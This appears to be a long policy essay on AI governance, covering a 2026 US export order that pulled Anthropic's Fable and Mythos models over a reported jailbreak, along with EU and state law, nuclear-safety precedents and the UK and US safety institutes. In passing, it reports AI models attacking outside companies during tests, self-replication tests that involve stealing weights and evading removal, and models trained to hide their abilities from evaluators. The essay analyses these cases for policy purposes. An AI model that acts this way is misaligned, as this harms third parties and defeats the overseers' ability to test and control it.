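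The published evidence on the technical dispute favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. An administration official maintained that no other model reached the level of Mythos. The NSA's reasoning would be the obvious check on both sides' claims, but officials told reporters only the agency's conclusion.

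The bypass may not have been the only motive for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects it to fears that China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for the earlier Mythos model and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links with China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

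### The talks and the terms

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by 14 June. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported planned meetings with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the president's science adviser. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan.

Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when access could resume. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the export act requires before the government lists a new technology for control.

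On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick's letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, recorded three promises. Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The company's own list was more specific:

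- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, officials would get earlier access to the models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft's criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. No agreed scale existed in June, so officials and Anthropic had no common way to decide whether the Amazon finding justified a recall.

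### How well the order worked

The order was very quick as an emergency measure. Both models were offline nine hours after the government's first deadline call and the day after Amazon's warning. But it worked only because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. If Fable had been an open-weight model, people would already have had three days to copy it.

The process gave Anthropic little chance to contest the evidence. The export act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can appeal within Commerce, to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, or argue in court that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case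 once access returned, as its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The order ended through negotiation, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

The order also did not fit the stated danger well. If a bypass makes a model dangerous, the model is also dangerous when Americans use it. The ban shut out defenders in allied countries and some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. If officials were really worried about Chinese access to Mythos, a rule based on nationality made more sense, but a ban on every foreigner was still far broader than necessary.

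Export law is even less suited to loss of control, because it governs who receives a technology. When a model attacks outsiders from its developer's own test environment, there may be no foreign user. Commerce could threaten the developer's sales until it cooperated, but export law gives the department no obvious power to order better containment or monitoring inside an American company.

Fable came back with a new safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic worked with the government to train. By the company's figures, it blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the improvement may have been small. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable harder to use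 for cyber defence. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do what the bypass unlocked, blocking the bypass reduced the overall risk very little.

The order may have changed other companies' behaviour more than it changed Fable. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". One person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime", ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing.

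A staged launch can reduce risk, but the way Fable was withdrawn may discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon's warning led to the 18-day withdrawal of a product from a company it had invested in, and some of its employees joked that Amazon had "snitched". Another investor might tell only the developer about a similar flaw.

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

In the European Union, a civil body holds compulsory powers written for AI. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover.

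The act lets the Commission increase pressure on a provider in steps. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 allows it to test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 allows it to require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, but the Commission can act sooner in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

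The Commission's first known move was to send formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first of these to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. In others, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

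In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies had admitted that their models made unplanned attacks on other companies during tests. The Commission, a civil regulator, is using a compulsory power to investigate loss of control, which neither the NSA's cyber benchmark nor the export order was designed to address.

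The Commission's power over unreleased models is less certain. Some lawyers argue that the act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under that reading, the Commission can investigate an accident but can do little to prevent one. OpenAI or Anthropic may also contest that reading in court.

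### State laws in California and Illinois

American states have mostly compelled disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives officials no power to stop a release.

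Illinois has an audit law. Audits can catch a developer that publishes a good safety plan and then ignores it, which a reporting duty might miss. But audits examine what a company has already done, so they are poorly suited to an emergency like the one officials believed they faced in June.

| Power | What it can compel | How quickly | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order | A licence before foreigners may use a model | Hours | Within Commerce, with narrow grounds in court |
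| EU AI Act | Information, testing, risk reduction, withdrawal from the EU market | Normally at least ten working days' notice of a measure, less if urgent | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | 24 hours or 15 days after an incident | State courts, if the attorney general seeks a penalty |

### The missing federal statute

Export law was clearly the fastest of these tools. Supporters of security ownership can add that it was available when officials wanted it, whereas Congress had passed no civil law for suspending an unsafe model. No American AI agency had a statute written for its hazard, as the ozone regulators did. This supports the supporters' premise 3, that civil ownership would supply too little.

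The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports. The NSA contributed a technical opinion, and putting it in charge probably would not have sped up the order or made the evidence easier to challenge.

Rozenshtein recounts that days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Congress could combine this proposal with the speed of the export order by letting a civil agency suspend a model for a few days. The agency would have to show its evidence to a judge, in secret if necessary, before extending the suspension.

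## The argument that security agencies put winning before risk reduction

Premise 4 of the case for security ownership is that security officials will use their money, experts, access and legal force to reduce risk. Critics reply with an argument about incentives:

- Governments judge an agency by how well it carries out its mission.
- A security agency's mission is to gain or keep an advantage over rivals.
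- Some safety measures cost time or capability, and so reduce that advantage.
- When safety and advantage conflict, therefore, a security agency lets safety give way.

The argument applies only when winning and risk reduction conflict, and much safety work does not involve such a conflict. It also assumes that nobody outside a security agency can overrule the agency. A general who wants to skip a test still has to run it if Congress requires it and somebody checks. Civil ministries can face a similar temptation when their job is to promote an industry, so critics need to show that rivalry between states makes the temptation worse.

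### Where safety and advantage agree

Preventing theft of model weights is the clearest case where the same work serves both winning and risk reduction. A rival that copies a model's weights gets the model's abilities at once and can run it without safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A security agency has a strong reason to provide that help, because it would lose its lead if the weights were stolen.

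*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping AI away from terrorists with measures modelled on controls over nuclear and chemical materials. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their model weights, and companies would block malicious users. A state that cared only about its own advantage would also want all these measures, because they would make it harder for its enemies to misuse AI.

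An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw can report it for repair or keep it for spying. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. Hackers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted British hospitals.

Winning and reducing risk conflict most over measures that slow or restrain the agency's own side. Delaying a training run gives a rival time to catch up. Publishing a model's weaknesses informs enemies as well as researchers. Limits on domestic surveillance protect citizens from their own government, but they also deny an intelligence agency powers it may want.

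### Deudney and Levy on environmental security

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist then at Princeton, objected to security language for environmental problems in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. American environmentalists had begun to call pollution a threat to national security, and Congress had just adopted a $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. Deudney thought the two subjects had little in common, for four reasons:

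- Disease, accidents and earthquakes also kill people, and if "security" covers everything harmful, the word explains nothing.
- Pollution ignores borders, and the people who cause it often live in the same country as those it harms, so there is nothing particularly national about the problem.
- Enemies plan their attacks, while pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities.
- Armies are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, while protecting the environment means changing how people build, farm and dispose of waste.

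He also doubted that a sense of crisis would last long enough to change people's habits. And because national feeling depends on having an enemy, Americans might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than in the United States.

Deudney's point about intention applies to loss of control, which would be unintended, as pollution is, but not to misuse. His point about organization applies less well, since a handful of companies build frontier models and most people would not have to change how they live. A security agency poorly suited to AI safety might also only be ineffective, which is a milder criticism than saying it puts winning first.

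Marc Levy, another political scientist, accepted that ozone loss could threaten American security but saw little use in saying so. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, he argued that calling it a security threat would change neither the analysis nor the remedy, and that the alarm might draw attention to the costs of acting. Levy thought the American response in the late 1980s may have worked so well because people saw ozone loss as a public-health and chemical hazard. This is plausible, but it is a reading of one case, and there is no way to test whether a security label would have changed the outcome.

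### Sears on threats to all humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, offered a reason why labelling a threat as national might do harm. In his dissertation, he examined why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against threats to humanity. Its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing ways of presenting such a threat. The great powers may agree to restrain themselves if their leaders believe that humanity is in danger, but they put national power first if their leaders believe that another nation threatens their own.

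Sears thought three things decide which account wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much each account's domestic supporters influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. He studied attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

The atomic case fits his theory well. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither trusted the other, and the talks failed.

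Biological weapons are a harder case for this argument. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and governments agreed on a treaty banning them. But this also served American interests, because officials had concluded that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could make weaker states more dangerous. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. The episode shows that states can restrain themselves when they give up little by doing so, which is weaker evidence than if they had put humanity's interests above their own.

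The effect of the framing itself is also hard to isolate. Intense rivalry could produce both the national language and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would achieve little. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found some sign that the language and the failure to cooperate at least go together. In their American texts on AI, the code for regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while militarization overlapped with "adversary" 18 times.

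Sears regarded the ozone hole as at least a partial success for framing a threat as a matter of humanity's security, whereas Levy thought ozone policy succeeded without any security framing. Neither credits national security for the success.

### How an arms race can change the accepted level of risk

An agency can run every required test and still accept too much danger if the pass mark is too low. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race with China is lowering the pass mark. They compare current practice with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project and later in commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should measure risks and leave democratic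 institutions to decide how much was acceptable.

Safety engineers express such limits as numbers. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level fails between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level fails at most once in 10,000. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, which missed 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts, would be at the lowest level. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies' safety frameworks often give no number and only make promises, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

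Their paper supports the critics of security ownership less than its title suggests. It mainly accuses AI companies and AI safety organizations of using the supposed race to replace strict engineering standards with looser tests. Many of the strict standards came from defence and nuclear engineers during the Cold War, when the arms race was real, so rivalry does not have to lower standards. The paper better supports a narrower worry, that defence officials will relax their standards if suppliers persuade them that delay means defeat.

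Khlaaf and Myers West also question whether skipping safety work brings any advantage. Commercial models can contain weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and an unreliable targeting system may kill the wrong people and lose the battle. If they are right, an agency that understood its own interests would insist on safety. But officials get credit for meeting this year's deadline, and a weakness may not show until after they have left the job.

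In 2025, Leicht expected security involvement to intensify the race by turning a commercial competition into a military one, and thought the change would be hard to reverse. Companies and the Pentagon both have a reason to keep the arrangement once information is secret, the companies depend on defence contracts, and the Pentagon has a budget for the work. A civil department can also become protective of its budget, but it has less power to hide the results from its critics.

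### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks companies are even less likely than security officials to put safety first. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will have some form of project to build human-level AI. He expects it to work through defence contracts or a joint venture, with researchers in a secure location. He gives three main reasons for wanting it.

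Aschenbrenner's first reason for favouring government control is the chain of command. He expects AI far more capable than people to become the most powerful military weapon, and he does not want a chief executive to control it. He argues that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. His second reason is theft. He thinks no private company could stop China from stealing the model weights if China made that its top priority. Preventing the theft would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centres.

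His third reason is a direct reply to the critics. Competing companies cannot easily slow down alone, but a single national effort could build a lead over China and use part of that lead for safety work. If the United States were two years ahead, it could delay three months and still be well ahead.

Aschenbrenner's own example shows how this could go wrong. Officials see ambiguous signs that the next system may be unsafe and consider a three-month delay. Then they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admits he is not confident that a government project would handle such a choice well, and claims only that leaving it to start-ups would be worse.

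Officials also have to recognize a lead before they can use it to reduce risk, and in past contests they have sometimes failed to recognize one. The United States built the atomic bomb largely for fear that Germany would get one first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere close, yet the work continued at full speed, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving for that reason. Around 1960 many American politicians and Air Force analysts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful.

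### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues share many of the critics' fears but reach a different conclusion. They count loss of control as a threat to national security, along with rival states and terrorists. By their definition, a government that beat China with a system it could not control would have failed at national security. This challenges the critics' assumption that a security mission is only about rivals.

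But Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of what the critics say about how officials behave. They warn that rivalry could push officials to accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control, because falling behind seems even worse. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton is said to have set on the chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which was three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times higher. Compton's figure comes from a 1959 interview, so it is weak evidence of how the wartime project made its decisions. Still, the scientists did calculate the danger while working for the Army.

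They propose making recklessness a losing strategy. They oppose an American project to monopolize advanced AI because they expect China to sabotage or attack it. They want each great power to understand that if it sought dominance, rivals would disable its AI projects by hacking them or, if necessary, bombing data centres. An agency that cared only about winning would then have a selfish reason to be careful.

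*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that this kind of deterrence could slow both sides, but doubts that it could stop them permanently. It also warns of military escalation, because missile strikes would be the only threat left if both sides protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage. The scheme might make AI development more cautious but also make war more likely.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons plants

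The nuclear record is a harder test because the United States put reactors and weapons under several owners, and there are decades of results. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the bomb programme from the Army. Civilians ran the Commission, but its main work was making weapons. In 1954 Congress also told it to promote private nuclear power and regulate the safety of that power.

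The US Atomic Energy Commission did not always put safety first. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an estimate of the damage from a severe reactor accident, and the results were worse than the earlier estimate. The commission did not release them until 1973. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own specialists said they doubted that its cooling rules were adequate, and it later tightened them.

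In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulated power plants, and a separate agency for research and weapons. The new regulator showed some independence in March 1979, when it shut five reactors because of errors in their earthquake calculations. But the split had not solved every safety problem. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

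This history supports the claim that an agency's mission can distort its judgement of safety. But the mission that conflicted with reactor safety was promoting an industry, and civilians were in charge. A civil department that both promotes and regulates AI could make the same mistake.

The weapons plants are stronger evidence against security ownership, because the government put production there ahead of the safety of workers and neighbours for decades. The new regulator had no authority over the plants, so the agency that made the bombs, later the Energy Department, went on judging the safety of its own factories in secret. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Its contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Congress had created an outside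 safety board for defence nuclear sites in 1988, but it could only make recommendations, not issue orders.

### The Navy's reactors

The United States Navy is the best counterexample. It has run nuclear-powered ships since 1955 and reports no reactor accident that harmed people or the environment. Outsiders can't check every detail because much of the programme is secret, but a serious release of radiation in a foreign port would have been hard to hide. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. Investigators did not blame either loss on a reactor accident, although a reactor shutdown may have prevented the *Thresher* from driving back to the surface.

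Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than three decades. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for other admirals to overrule him. His office controlled reactor design and crew training, and he personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors.

Rickover gave up performance for reliability. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in one submarine, the *Seawolf*, and replaced it with a water-cooled one after about two years. The Soviet Union later used liquid-metal reactors in its Alfa-class submarines, which were faster than anything in the American fleet. The coolant in the first Alfa solidified in 1972 and ruined the reactor. The US Navy therefore accepted slower submarines during an arms race, which is not what we would expect if the critics were right.

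The Navy had strong reasons to be careful, because a submarine needed a safe reactor to work. The crew lived a few steps from the reactor, and in an accident the Navy could lose the ship and access to foreign ports.

Military ownership alone does not explain this record. In January 1961 an experimental Army reactor in Idaho, called SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators. Pulling out a single control rod by hand was enough to set it off. That July a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its cooling, and eight of the crew died within weeks. The Soviet Navy had the same kind of mission as the American Navy, and its crews were just as exposed, but it had rushed K-19 into service to catch up with American missile submarines, and nobody with Rickover's authority stopped it.

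### Locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop an unauthorized launch. Scientists at the weapons laboratories developed locks that kept a weapon from working without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe.

Some commanders resisted the locks because they feared that one would jam, or that the code would not arrive in time during a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have made them useless as a safeguard. The Air Force denied this. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s.

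Weapons scientists built the locks, and elected politicians made the armed forces use them. Both groups were necessary, because Congress could not have designed a lock and the commanders showed little sign of asking for one.

Accidental detonation took longer to deal with. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, warned that some older weapons might go off in a fire or crash. The Air Force was slow to modify or withdraw them, and it kept one suspect type of missile on bombers ready for take-off until the defence secretary ordered it removed in 1990. That order came sixteen years after Sandia's warning, whereas the presidential order on locks came about two years after the tour of Europe. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that security organizations may act faster against a possible thief or disloyal officer than against an accident that has not happened yet.

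### What made the difference

The nuclear cases differ most in who would suffer from a failure and who could overrule the agency. A reactor accident at sea would have hurt the Navy immediately, and Rickover had the authority to prevent one. At the weapons plants, pollution slowly harmed workers and neighbours while the agency met its production targets, and no outside regulator could force the agency to stop. Commanders worried that a weapon's lock might fail in war, while the president also had to worry that someone might use a bomb without permission.

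Some AI risks resemble the submarine reactor. If a military system turned on its operators, the armed forces would be among the first to suffer, so they would have good reason to test it well. Other risks are closer to the weapons plants. When warning signs appear in a training run, a delay sets the agency back immediately, while the harm from continuing is uncertain and would fall on the whole public. The victims of excessive surveillance are also outside the agency. The critics' argument is strongest for this second kind of risk.

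Rickover also had an advantage that no AI agency has yet. Physicists understood how a reactor worked, so his staff could write down what safe operation meant and train people to follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe control of fast-improving AI as an open-ended problem whose requirements are unclear and keep changing. Military discipline may help people follow a good procedure, but it doesn't help them work out what the procedure should be.

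A proposal from August 2026 tries to supply the missing outsiders. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, no longer treats a security takeover as avoidable. The risks are real, Leicht argues, and frightened officials will act on them whatever anyone thinks of the principle. The best remaining course is to divide the power:

- Civil agencies should keep a share of the decisions, so that intelligence agencies cannot claim to be the only ones who understand the risks.
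- Congress should pass at least a minimal law soon, because laws passed in a crisis tend to give the executive more power.
- Independent evaluators should test models, and should become good enough at it that the government has little reason to move the work inside the NSA.
- An investigator of AI incidents should have the power to demand evidence, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after air crashes.

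Leicht also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those on joint projects between developers and the government. This would help most where secrecy hides a danger from outsiders, as it did at the weapons plants.

The proposal fits the nuclear record quite well. It would let security agencies deal with theft and hostile states, where their interests mostly match the public's, while other people watched for risks the agencies might neglect. Leicht admits that none of it would withstand a government determined to take control. Outside evaluators are especially vulnerable because they depend on access that officials or companies can withdraw. Unless Congress gave someone outside the security agencies the power to stop an unsafe project, the evaluators, like the board that oversees the weapons plants, could recommend changes but not order them.

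## Two safety institutes after their turn to security: Britain and the United States

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI are the closest either country has to the outside evaluators Leicht proposes. Both formally remain in civil departments, but since 2025 both have taken on more work described as national security. In November 2026 AISI's directors publicly warned the prime minister that people might lose control of AI, while CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its assessments of models. This difference suggests that security framing alone does not determine how such an institute behaves.

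### What Britain changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown in the previous 18 months. Three days before the Munich announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, so ministers may also have wanted to please Washington.

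Kyle told the committee that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He left bias to other programmes in his department, including one that funds ways of making AI systems fairer. AISI's new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle also instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, objected that ministers had deliberately cut bias out of AISI's work. It feared this would leave people exposed to harms the government had earlier promised to tackle. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the government's announcement that AISI had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) likewise told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the risks he listed were priorities the team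 had "always focussed on".

Hogarth and Kyle were mostly right about AISI's past work, since its early tests concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. But in early 2024 the institute also published a small study of whether a chatbot's career advice changed with a person's class and sex, so the renaming did end some of its work. Biased decisions harm people even when nobody intends the bias, so losing this work weakens risk reduction unless the department's other programmes do it equally well.

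Kyle's letter partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that some risks would come "from the models themselves". But a sentence in a minister's letter does not commit any staff, so AISI's later publications are better evidence of whether it works on these risks.

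### AISI's later work on loss of control

In April 2025, two months after the renaming, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. To do this without help, a model would have to get money or computing power, steal its own weights, install them elsewhere and avoid removal. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks at cloud companies and banks. The study concluded that models of that time could not yet complete the whole sequence, but those models are now well behind the frontier.

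In December 2025 AISI researchers and outside partners reported an experiment in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities when tested. A second team could not reliably identify those models. If a model hid its abilities without being deliberately trained to, a test before release would make it look safer than it was.

Neither study fits Kyle's list of weapons and crimes, and nor does a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) features on its website. AISI has therefore kept a broader programme than its new name suggests. These publications don't show how many staff work on misuse and how many on loss of control, so the balance could have shifted towards misuse without outsiders noticing.

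AISI made its strongest statement on loss of control at the end of November 2026, in a published four-page letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They had found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also wrote that AI that builds its own successors without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

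The directors called themselves "highly uncertain" that AI would outpace people's ability to control it, and their warning is a judgement about the future, not a test result. It rests partly on AISI's work on hacking. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. AISI designed these tests to measure misuse, but they also showed how fast models were learning to work without people.

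Burnham acted on the letter quickly. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and make human control of AI the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other countries will be able to use its expertise. These are still plans, and agreement among twenty governments will be hard to get. But AISI, an institute with "security" in its name, had put loss of control at the top of a prime minister's agenda.

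AISI has less influence over companies than over ministers. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, Taylor (2026) described it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it could not force OpenAI and Anthropic to keep submitting new ones if, as reported in September, they stopped. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Burnham instead asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

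### CAISI under the second Trump administration

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left. Kyle had cited national security as his reason for renaming the British institute, but Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He still gave CAISI mostly security work: testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. He also told it to guard against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which has more to do with trade than safety.

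CAISI kept publishing under its new name. In September 2025 it released a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found DeepSeek's models less capable and far easier for an attacker to hijack. The comparison gave users useful warnings and also suited a government that wanted other countries to buy American products.

In April 2026 the White House abruptly asked CAISI's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only a few days after he started, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials felt that the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. The same report says that in May White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the White House finished its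 executive order on frontier models. The Journal did not name its sources for either account.

Chris Fall, the next director, resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported his departure on 21 July, and Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. By November the head of NIST, a large standards agency, was also CAISI's acting director and therefore in charge of American model testing.

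### The halt on publication

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The Journal's unnamed sources said one of them was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. He and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in model testing, and the order was a victory for both.

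Some of their colleagues saw the halt as a struggle over who would evaluate models, and were annoyed that the order set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI spoke up for CAISI in talks with the administration. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow the release of new models. A White House spokeswoman denied any division, saying that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

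Officials had some reason for secrecy, since detailed results can help attackers, and CAISI's staff kept testing models and sharing what they learned with other agencies. But Britain's AISI published its findings on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that same summer while working closely with GCHQ's cyber centre, which suggests that an institute can publish useful results without revealing the dangerous details.

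The halt also outlasted the reason officials gave for it. They finished the order's testing framework by 1 August, but CAISI was still not publishing in November. Officials could reply that carrying out the order involves more than finishing the framework. Meanwhile, the public has had to learn about CAISI's work from developers. Anthropic, for example, made public CAISI's verdict on Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

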